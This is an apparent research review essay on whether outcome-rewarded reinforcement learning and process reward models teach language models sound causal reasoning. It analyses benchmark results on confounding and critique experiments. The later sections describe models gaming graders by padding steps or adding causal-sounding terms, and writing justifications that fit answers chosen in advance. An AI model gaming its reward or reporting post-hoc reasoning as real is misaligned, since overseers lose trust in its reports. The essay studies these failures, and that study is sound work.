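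The proof covers a transformer with one simplified layer, where only some of the weights are trained, using exact gradients rather than estimates from samples. The positive result also requires each training problem to be either quite easy or quite hard, although Ran-Milo and colleagues find in experiments that this isn't necessary. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, on systems of arithmetic equations in which some variables depend on others. The table gives its accuracy on problems of difficulty 15.

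| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training on problems easier than the test problems worked much better than training on equally difficult ones, though training on only very simple problems also failed. In a version where the relevant variables formed a single chain, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back and then calculating forward along it.

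These results are good evidence that reward on answers can select a sound procedure from several that could earn nearly the same reward. They don't involve a competing spurious cue, and the proof that one-step answers fail rules out a cue that always gives the right answer. If the correct endpoint had the higher number in 95% of training problems, choosing the higher number would at first earn far more reward than an unreliable walk. The theorem doesn't establish whether the walk would ever replace that shortcut.

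### Training on causal questions

Lu and colleagues applied RLVR directly to causal questions, giving models complete SCMs with ten binary variables. For each of Pearl's three levels, they generated 8,000 training questions from 80 causal models and 8,000 test questions from 200 others. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes, mainly with GRPO and 32 sampled responses per question. A correct answer added 0.8 to the reward, and the right format added up to 0.2. For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning to train the same models to give the correct distribution without reasoning first.

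The table gives accuracy when training and testing used the same level. "Before" refers to the original model with instructions to reason.

| Level | Model size | Before | After RLVR | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 3B | 16% | 50% | 56% |
| Intervention | 7B | 51% | 90% | 58% |
| Intervention | 32B | 89% | 97% | 70% |
| Association | 3B | 7% | 26% | 36% |
| Association | 7B | 19% | 57% | 40% |
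| Association | 32B | 59% | 78% | 48% |
| Counterfactual | 3B | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| Counterfactual | 7B | 7% | 14% | 15% |
| Counterfactual | 32B | 11% | 16% | 18% |

RLVR did much better than supervised fine-tuning on interventional and associational questions for the two larger models. Part of the advantage comes from reasoning itself, since the original 32B model with reasoning beat the fine-tuned 32B model without it. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of RLVR, Lu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question from the original 7B model, kept those with correct answers, and trained the model to imitate them. It then scored 76% on interventional and 40% on associational questions, well below RLVR's 90% and 57%.

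Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR continuing to sample from the model as it improves. GRPO also makes wrong responses less likely, while imitation uses only the right ones. Both methods select responses by their final answers, so the difference doesn't come from judging the reasoning better.

RLVR on interventional questions raised the 7B model's score on those questions from 51% to 90%. RLVR on associational questions alone raised it to 88%, which is more than nine tenths of the same improvement. Most of what the model learned must therefore be useful for both kinds of question, such as how to sum over the variables that a question leaves open. On the hardest interventional questions, the share of the model's traces that summed over these variables a few at a time rose from 40% to 98%.

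When o4-mini checked the traces for reasoning errors, it found the following shares of faulty ones.

| Model | Intervention, before and after | Association, before and after | Counterfactual, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 40%, 16% | 68%, 50% | 94%, 89% |
| 32B | 5%, 5% | 29%, 28% | 84%, 78% |

The 7B model clearly made fewer errors on interventional questions after training. Lu and colleagues list confusing intervention with observation among the errors that RLVR reduced. But they count it together with wrong formulas and unjustified assumptions of independence, so we can't tell how much that confusion declined. For the 32B model, the rate of these errors hardly changed at the first two levels, even though accuracy rose by 8 and 19 points. Better copying of numbers and fewer arithmetic slips may explain some of that rise.

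The 3B model learned to answer interventional questions mostly without explicit reasoning. The share of its traces with no explicit summation rose from 36% to 80%. Its accuracy also rose, but almost entirely on the easiest questions, where it reached 90%. It scored only 9% on questions with three or four relevant variables. Its step-by-step calculations had rarely succeeded before training, so direct guesses earned more reward. The earlier formula applies here too, but this time it favors guessing, because training increases the use of whichever method is right more often.

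On counterfactual questions, the models never used a method that would have worked. One such method makes two copies of the network, one for what happened and one for the imagined change, and gives both the same noise. Lu and colleagues found no attempt at this in the traces they read, before or after training, and describing the method in the prompt did not help. If a method's share s is zero, the slope is also zero. The models did much better on small counterfactual problems without random mechanisms, where the 7B model rose from 67% to 85%.

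### Mistakes that the answer check misses

Checking only the final answer can easily miss when a model confuses setting a variable with observing it, as an example problem from Lu and colleagues shows. In the problem, v4 affects v8, and v8 is the only cause of v2. An untrained 3B model had to find the distribution of v2 after someone set v8 to 1, and it treated the intervention as an observation. Its answer was wrong because of other errors. With correct arithmetic, it would have answered correctly despite the confusion, because v2 is 0 with probability 0.97 either way.

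The same problem contains a confounded pair, v8 and v6. The variable v4 affects v7 and v8, which both affect v6. If someone sets v8 to 1, the probability that v6 is 0 is 0.5140. If v8 happens to be 1, the probability is 0.5143. The check rounds both to 0.51, so it would accept a response that ignores the confounding.

Lu and colleagues removed the interventional test questions where the intervention made no measurable difference, which left 2,098 of 8,000 in the main analysis. A model could therefore have ignored the intervention in about three quarters of the questions and still answered correctly. The training questions came from the same generator, so the reward probably favoured the correct reading in only a minority of them. That was still enough for the correct reading to earn more reward on average. The mistaken method, conditioning on an observation, also usually takes more work than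 fixing a variable, so it lacked the simplicity that natural shortcuts often have.

The prompts supplied the whole causal model, including every common cause, so no confounding was hidden. If a prompt instead gave only the records of X and Y and asked for P(Y=1|do(X=1)), the two coin worlds would produce identical prompts with different correct answers. If 70% of the training problems came from the confounded world, the best policy would be to always answer 0.5, which would be right 70% of the time. The model would learn from reward which world is more common in training, and no amount of reasoning could raise its accuracy further. Language-model agents that can run experiments can avoid this problem by collecting the missing data themselves.

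### Whether the reasoning produces the answer

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, study what causes a model's own answer, which is a separate question from whether the model learns about causes in the world. Their variables are the instruction, the hidden "thinking" that some models produce first, the written reasoning steps, and the answer. They change one of these, hold the others fixed, and measure how much the accuracy of the answer falls.

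They test the written steps by replacing them with random reasoning, and test the instruction by adding a remark that suggests a wrong answer. If only the steps have a statistically significant effect, they classify the process as a causal chain, which they regard as ideal. If only the instruction has such an effect, the written steps are more like an explanation of an answer the model already had. The table compares GPT-4, an earlier model without a separate thinking stage, with DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RLVR.

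| Task | GPT-4, own steps and random steps | DeepSeek-R1, own steps and random steps |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.8%, 99.4% | 99.6%, 27.8% |
| Multiplication | 81.6%, 4.0% | 99.0%, 65.2% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 70.8%, 62.6% | 89.3%, 79.3% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 68.6%, 63.7% | 79.9%, 63.7% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 68.8%, 68.3% | 80.7%, 74.0% |

Fu and colleagues classify DeepSeek-R1 as a causal chain on four of these five tasks and GPT-4 on two. The classification depends on statistical significance, so it can make a partial effect look complete. On LogiQA, DeepSeek-R1 counts as a causal chain although it kept over 90% of its accuracy with random steps. On multiplication, both models received the same label, although GPT-4 depended on its steps far more than DeepSeek-R1 did. The hidden thinking had almost no direct effect on DeepSeek-R1's answers, since replacing it while keeping the written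 steps lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, but it may still influence the answers by shaping those steps.

The two models differ in much more than RLVR, so this comparison can't isolate its effect. Fu and colleagues also tracked models during RLVR and report that the link from reasoning to answer consistently strengthened. They found no such improvement from distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's reasoning. The result from tracking models during RLVR is better evidence because it compares a model with its own earlier versions.

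The puzzle with two chains suggests why RLVR might have this effect. When a problem is too hard to answer in one step, responses that use their own intermediate results are right more often, so training makes them more common. Training doesn't favor them on problems the model can solve without written steps. In this test, DeepSeek-R1's dependence on its steps hurt it on addition, because it followed random reasoning to wrong answers on sums that GPT-4 still got right.

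Reasoning can also be wrong even when it strongly influences the answer. Suppose a model writes that Y is 1 in 74% of cases with X=1, concludes that setting X to 1 gives Y=1 with probability 0.74, and changes its answer whenever someone edits that line. This would pass as a causal chain because the reasoning produces the answer, but the answer is still wrong in the confounded world. Chen and colleagues observed the opposite failure in the tests with altered rules, where outcome-trained models often restated the new order of operations correctly and then calculated in the old one.

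## Does judging the reasoning instead of the answer help?

An answer check gives full reward to a response that reaches the right answer through a false assumption. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the reasoning, so it could penalise the false assumption and still reward the sound steps. Whether it does depends on what its scores measure and where its training labels come from.

### Credit for single steps

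Suppose a model writes ten steps and makes its only mistake in the seventh. Outcome reward makes all ten steps less likely, including the six good ones before the mistake. A PRM that detects the mistake can reward the first six steps and penalise the seventh. Outcome reward can eventually sort good steps from bad ones too, but it may need many more samples.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, credit the distinction between process and outcome supervision to Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023). Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of solutions to maths problems, then trained a verifier to predict their judgements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that this verifier improved on one trained on final answers by about 8%.

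Human labels are expensive, so some later methods derive step labels from final answers. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a verifier on outcomes, then uses the verifier's score for an unfinished solution to estimate the chance that it will reach a correct answer. If the score drops enough after a step, the method labels that step a mistake.

Labels of this kind assign credit more finely but add no information about causes. In the earlier problems, the policy must find P(Y=1|do(X=1)) from records of X and Y alone. If 70% of these problems come from the twin world, a verifier trained on their outcomes scores the step "X causes Y" above the alternatives in all of them, including those from the confounded world.

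It also matters whether the reward for a step is the estimated chance of success or the change in that chance. Suppose a model can start a solution with method A, which succeeds 80% of the time whatever follows, or with method B, which succeeds if the right second step follows and fails otherwise. The estimates come from a reference policy that chooses at random at both points, so its chance of success at the start is 65%.

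| Solution | Sum of estimated chances | Sum of changes | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Method B with the right second step | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 | 1 |

Rewarding the chances favours method A, although method B can succeed every time. Rewarding the changes gives the correct ranking, and the totals differ by exactly the true difference of 0.2. The change is the advantage function of the reference policy, and Jia and colleagues prove that, in general, maximising the sum of advantages gives the same best policy as maximising the outcome reward.

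Like reward shaping, a process reward built from advantages can help a learner find the best policy sooner, but it can't change which policy is best. This guarantee is also a limitation when cues are confounded.

### When outcome supervision is nearly as good

Jia and colleagues also compare how much data the two kinds of supervision need. One dataset records a reward at every step, and the other records only the total. A learner with only the totals can fit a step-by-step reward function whose sums match them. When it uses the fitted rewards to estimate the value of a new policy π, its error is at most a constant times

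$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of recorded attempts, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient $C_{sa}$ compares the new policy with the one that collected the data:

$$C_{sa} = \max_{h}\ \sup_{s,a}\ \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h, a_h)}{d^{data}(s_h, a_h)}$$

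As the number of steps grows, outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision, provided the data cover what the new policy does. Coverage is measured by the probability that the new policy reaches a given state at step h and takes a given action there, divided by the same probability for the policy that produced the data. This ratio must stay bounded, so the data must include reasonably many examples of every state and action that the new policy uses.

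This is a much weaker condition than covering whole sequences of actions. Suppose the recorded policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, the state is only the step number, and the new policy always takes the first action. The coverage coefficient is then 2, while the corresponding ratio for whole sequences is 2²⁰, or about a million.

A language model lacks this advantage because its state at each token is all the text so far. The final state contains the entire response, so covering every state and action amounts to covering every response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss training on preferences. Their theorem is more reassuring for tasks such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state.

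In the theorem, the step rewards also add up to the outcome reward, so both datasets measure the same thing at different levels of detail. A PRM that penalises a false causal assumption in a response with the right answer measures something the outcome reward doesn't, so the theorem doesn't show whether such a reward would help.

### How a step-checker can approve a false cause

Existing process reward models (PRMs) may measure little beyond the outcome. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a 7B model solve maths and coding problems, and human raters with software checkers judged the intermediate steps. The scores of two PRMs followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Sound reasoning that ended in a wrong answer scored nearly as low as thoroughly bad reasoning, and lucky guesses scored about as high as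 good solutions. Wang and colleagues blame the usual training data, which consist of reasoning traces filtered by their final answers.

Even a PRM that scored each step perfectly on the available evidence could not distinguish the two coin worlds, because their records are identical. The inference from those records that X raises Y is true in the twin world and false in the confounded one, but a checker given only the trace and the records must score it the same in both.

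A well-informed checker could reject the inference in both worlds, since correlation alone doesn't establish a cause. The checker would be right that the step is unjustified, but would penalise a true conclusion in the twin world and still not know that the link is false in the confounded one. To learn that, the checker needs records of rounds in which somebody set X.

Checking for consistency is weaker still. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) describes an automatic judge that isn't given the right answer. It checks that the required parts of the reasoning are present, that they don't contradict each other, that the final label follows from them, and that the model hasn't simply adopted a user's hint. Chang states that incorrect but consistent reasoning will pass.

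An experiment by Chang and Geng suggests that a checker depends heavily on outside knowledge. A language model judged 102 responses in which GPT-4 Turbo had answered a causal question wrongly. When the model saw the scenario and the reasoning, it found associational reasoning about an intervention in 36.3% of the responses. When it saw only a causal graph extracted from the reasoning, it found this error in 13.7% and rated the structure of the reasoning more highly. Its verdicts in the two conditions agreed no better than chance. A graph that omits a confounder can look well formed, and noticing the omission requires some knowledge of the subject.

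### Length as a confounded cue

A grader is also a learner, so it can pick up spurious links from its training labels. The coin game is an example if C is a solver's ability, X is the length of a step and Y is whether the step is correct. Able solvers tend to write long steps and to get them right, but length has no effect on correctness. As in the game, 74% of long steps and 26% of short ones are correct.

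A grader that can't follow the mathematics can make good predictions about steps other people wrote by scoring long ones at 0.74 and short ones at 0.26. But training a model against this grader uses those predictions to guide how the model writes its own steps. The model can lengthen its short steps, which raises their score from 0.26 to 0.74 without making any of them more likely to be correct. The same can happen with a confident tone, neat formatting or technical vocabulary.

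Researchers have begun to treat this as a causal problem. Wang and colleagues cite CoLD, a 2025 method that uses counterfactuals to reduce length bias in PRMs. Chang and Geng describe a 2025 proposal that uses causal graphs to identify which features of an answer drive its reward. A simple version is to pad or shorten a step without changing its content, then train the grader to give both versions the same score. This breaks the link between length and ability in the grader's data, as randomising X did in the coin game.

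The correction has to distinguish padding from useful work. Writing out intermediate results makes a response longer, but it can help a model solve hard problems, so penalising all length can reduce accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty lowered the average accuracy of three models by 2.5 to 3.2 points.

These edits are interventions on text, so they show what changes the grader's score, but not whether X affects Y. A grader with no length bias could still approve the false inference in the confounded world.

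### Rewarding steps that withstand perturbation

Wang and colleagues propose a process reward that they call causal and counterfactual, in a method named Group Causal Counterfactual Policy Optimization. The model divides its reasoning into marked episodes. At the end of each episode, the method takes the network's internal state, a vector u, and makes several slightly altered copies $\tilde u$. It then compares the answer probabilities q that follow from the original and from the copies:

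$$R_{cf} = E\!\left[e^{-\lVert q(u)-q(\tilde u)\rVert^2/\tau}\right] + 0.9\,E\!\left[\frac{\lVert \tilde u\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2+\varepsilon}\right]$$

The first term is largest when the alterations leave the answer probabilities unchanged. The second is meant to stop the model from earning reward with empty steps, and it falls if the alterations shrink the vector. τ and ε are constants. The method adds $0.8R_{cf}$ to the outcome reward, which it divides equally among the episodes.

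Wang and colleagues compared it with seven other training methods on six maths benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. GCPO, an earlier causal variant of GRPO, was the strongest baseline for all three models.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GCPO | Counterfactual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 60.3 | 60.7 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.3 | 52.4 | 53.7 | 55.9 |
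| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.6 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 71.8 |

The gains over GCPO are between 0.9 and 2.2 points, less than the "over 2.5%" that Wang and colleagues report against the baselines. The gains are consistent across models, and the method takes only about 1.2 times the computing time of GRPO. It therefore looks like a useful training technique for maths, but none of these benchmarks tests whether a model avoids a confounded cue.

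The perturbations alter the model's internal state. They don't intervene on the world or change the text. A model that has firmly learned the false claim that X causes Y will still answer 0.74 after a small perturbation, so it earns a high stability score. Wang and colleagues prove that their reward leads towards a policy based on the true causal factors, but the proof assumes that the perturbations cover the non-causal directions of the internal state. Those directions are hard to find, and in the two coin worlds nothing in the prompt could reveal them.

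The formula may also favour steps that don't affect the answer. If the model's answer is already determined, perturbing such a step later in the reasoning won't change it, so the stability term is close to its maximum. The second term doesn't prevent this because it depends on the vector's size, not on whether the step influenced anything.

### Critiquing frozen models

Chang and Geng report some of the most striking figures in favour of judging the reasoning. They prompted existing models in these experiments and did not train any. The questions came from CausalT5K, a benchmark that both helped to build. It contains 5,147 short scenarios, many with a trap such as confounding, selection bias or reverse causation (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026, *CausalT5k*). Chang and Geng used 1,360 scenarios that ask about interventions and are designed so that reasoning from correlation gives the wrong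 answer.

Each model first said whether a causal claim was valid, YES or NO. Chang and Geng then returned to the questions it had got wrong. In one condition, they asked whether it was sure and told it to re-evaluate the causal link. In the other, they told it that it had evaluated a claim incorrectly and gave it a critique from a "senior auditor". GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31.4% of its errors in the first condition and 90.5% in the second. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 24.5% and 77.6%. Three other models already corrected about 90% of their errors when simply asked if they were sure, so the critique had little left to add. (A sixth, Claude Sonnet 3.5, had made only 12 errors.)

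This comparison changes several things at once. In the critique condition, the model is told that its answer was wrong, which requires the answer key. The critique is a rationale that the benchmark's writers prepared for that question. Chang and Geng acknowledge that these conditions are favourable, and they separated these factors in a later experiment. In that experiment's label-free conditions, GPT-4o wrote the critique after seeing only the scenario and the model's reasoning. A false flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

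| What the model was told | GPT-4 Turbo, errors corrected | GPT-4 Turbo, false flips | GPT-5.2, errors corrected | GPT-5.2, false flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 53.5% | 6.1% | 93.8% | 0% |
| "Incorrect", no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| "Incorrect", benchmark critique | 89.4% | 6.1% | 92.6% | 14.3% |
| Label-free causal critique | 55.9% | 0% | 93.1% | 0% |
| Label-free critique without causal terms | 34.5% | 0% | 92.1% | 0% |
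| "Incorrect", label-free causal critique | 84.7% | 10.2% | 91.4% | 27.1% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark critique and the word "incorrect" together corrected 36 percentage points more errors than "Are you sure?". The word "incorrect" alone accounts for 28 of those points. The label-free causal critique, which needs no answer key, corrected 2.4 points more errors than "Are you sure?", or about four of the 170 questions. On a yes-or-no question, a model that chose its second answer by coin toss would correct half its errors on average.

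The label-free critique had better results in other runs on the same 170 questions. It corrected 59.4% in one and 64.1% in another, where "Are you sure?" corrected 52.9%. Critiques with causal content also did clearly better than critiques of similar length that avoided causal terms. Label-free causal critique therefore probably helps GPT-4 Turbo somewhat, but far less than the jump from 31.4% to 90.5% suggests.

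The GPT-5.2 results are harder to interpret because the model's behaviour reversed between runs. In February 2026, it got 3.7% of the 1,360 questions wrong. In April, with the same prompt and scoring, it got about 99% wrong. When asked if it was sure, it corrected 24.5% of its errors in February and 93.8% in April. Chang and Geng suggest that the provider may have changed the model, and they advise against comparing absolute rates across runs. The April results don't support their February description of GPT-5.2 as a "stubborn" model that resists correction without reasons.

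### Would doubt alone do as well?

A critique can correct a model's error by improving its reasoning about the case or by making it more likely to reject causal claims in general. This benchmark makes the two hard to separate. In the interventional part of CausalT5K, Geng and colleagues define a valid response as one that declines to endorse the causal claim until the missing information is available, so the right answer in Chang and Geng's yes-or-no version is presumably NO in most or all cases. A model that started answering NO to every causal claim would correct nearly all its errors without reasoning any better about them.

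One of their examples is the claim that printing money to pay war reparations caused hyperinflation in Weimar Germany. All six models endorsed it and gave accounts that Chang and Geng accept as historically accurate. The benchmark's answer is NO, because nobody has compared Weimar with governments that chose other policies. Every model that received the critique then changed its answer. That may reflect a better grasp of selection effects, but it may also show that models will drop a well-supported explanation when an auditor asks for a comparison that history can't provide.

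In the false-flip tests, label-free critiques caused no false flips in about 49 correct answers per condition, while the word "incorrect" without any critique caused about 30% to flip. This is good evidence that telling a model it is wrong makes it abandon right answers. The zero is weaker evidence that the critiques are safe, because with 49 cases the true rate could still be around 6%. More importantly, if the correct answers were already NO, a critique that made the model more suspicious of causal claims could only reinforce them, so these tests would not detect the added suspicion.

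The same problem affects the benchmark critique. When the model's original NO was right, the prepared rationale supported that NO, even though the prompt labeled the answer incorrect. This may explain why adding the rationale cut GPT-4 Turbo's false-flip rate from 30.6% to 6.1%.

Some of the reported figures also seem inconsistent. An earlier false-flip test lists rates of 0.5% and 8% for samples of 20 answers, but with 20 answers, every rate must be a multiple of 5%. If GPT-5.2 answered about 1,350 of 1,360 questions wrongly in April, the 49 correct answers used in the false-flip tests can't all have come from that run. Chang and Geng may have taken them from an earlier run.

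A better test would include claims for which YES is correct, such as the result of a randomised trial. If the model keeps its YES after a critique that raises irrelevant worries about confounding, its answer depends on the critique's content. The associational part of CausalT5K contains suitable claims. Geng and colleagues match traps with valid designs, such as randomised trials and natural experiments, and score acceptance of valid claims separately from rejection of invalid ones.

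Language models can be too sceptical. Chang found that Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid associational claims on a smaller version of the benchmark. His audit procedure adds to this risk by prompting the model to be "highly skeptical" after one failed check, and he warns that too strong a tone can make models refuse valid claims. In another experiment, Chang and Geng tested each model on 1,000 scenarios. GPT-3.5 gave a net 16 fewer correct answers after an authoritative critique than after a polite one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a net 7 fewer. GPT-4o was unaffected, and Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better.

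None of these text experiments lets the model set a variable and observe the result, so they test how it judges a case that somebody else has described, not whether it can find a cause for itself.

### Rewarding the look of good reasoning

Training a model on the quality of its reasoning requires a score that increases when the reasoning improves. Chang and Geng tested whether their reasoning score could pick the best of several responses to the same question, using four models, two set-ups and 132 questions. The table shows the accuracy for one set-up, along with the accuracy that a perfect choice would have achieved.

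| Model | Highest reasoning score | Random choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70.5% | 69.7% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.2% | 74.2% | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 81.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.9% | 69.7% | 70.5% |

In one set-up, choosing responses by reasoning score did no better than choosing at random. In the other, picking GPT-3.5's lowest-scoring response gave 72.7% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the highest-scoring one.

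Chang and Geng favor the explanation that reasoning quality and answer correctness are independent, though they concede that the score may contain no useful information. Independence is hard to reconcile with a benchmark whose questions are meant to make reasoning from correlation fail, because responses with sound causal reasoning should then be right more often. The score may instead be measuring how causal a response sounds.

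A policy trained on such a score would learn to sound more as if it were reasoning about causes. Careful reasoners mention possible confounders more often, just as they write longer steps, so these mentions predict good reasoning as long as nobody rewards them. Once the score rewards them, the model can easily add one to every response and leave the rest of its reasoning unchanged.

Models can already mention confounding without analyzing it. Chang and Geng examined 51 questions that five models had all failed to correct after critique. In a third of these, the models said that other factors might explain the association but didn't name the confounder or trace how it affected both variables. Geng and colleagues try to prevent this by giving no credit for a generic call for more research. A response must identify the threat to the claim and the specific information that would resolve it. This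 makes it harder to earn credit without the analysis, although a model trained on the requirement could still learn which threat usually goes with which kind of scenario.

The same concern applies to one of the best results for label-free critique. After the critique, 4.1% of GPT-4 Turbo's corrected traces still used associational reasoning for an interventional question, compared with 26.5% after "Are you sure?". GPT-4o judged this by reading the traces. A model that has just read a critique that mentions confounders and back-door paths is likely to repeat those terms, so part of the improvement may be in vocabulary rather than reasoning.

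The visible reasoning also may not be what produced the answer. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) noted that nobody could verify that a model's written reasoning had been causally necessary for its answer. Work from 2026 adds cases where the answer clearly doesn't follow from the reasoning. Chang describes responses that correctly identify confounding and then label the claim valid, especially when a user has pressed for that answer. One measure in Geng and colleagues' benchmark is the share of responses that detect a flaw but don't correct the answer.

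Chang's judge rejects such responses and makes the model retry until its reasoning and label agree. But the model can change either one to fit the other, and the judge passes the response in both cases. If training rewarded agreement, a model that had chosen its answer in advance could pass by writing a justification to match. The finished text would look the same either way, so only editing the reasoning, as in Fu and colleagues' test with random steps, could show which had happened.
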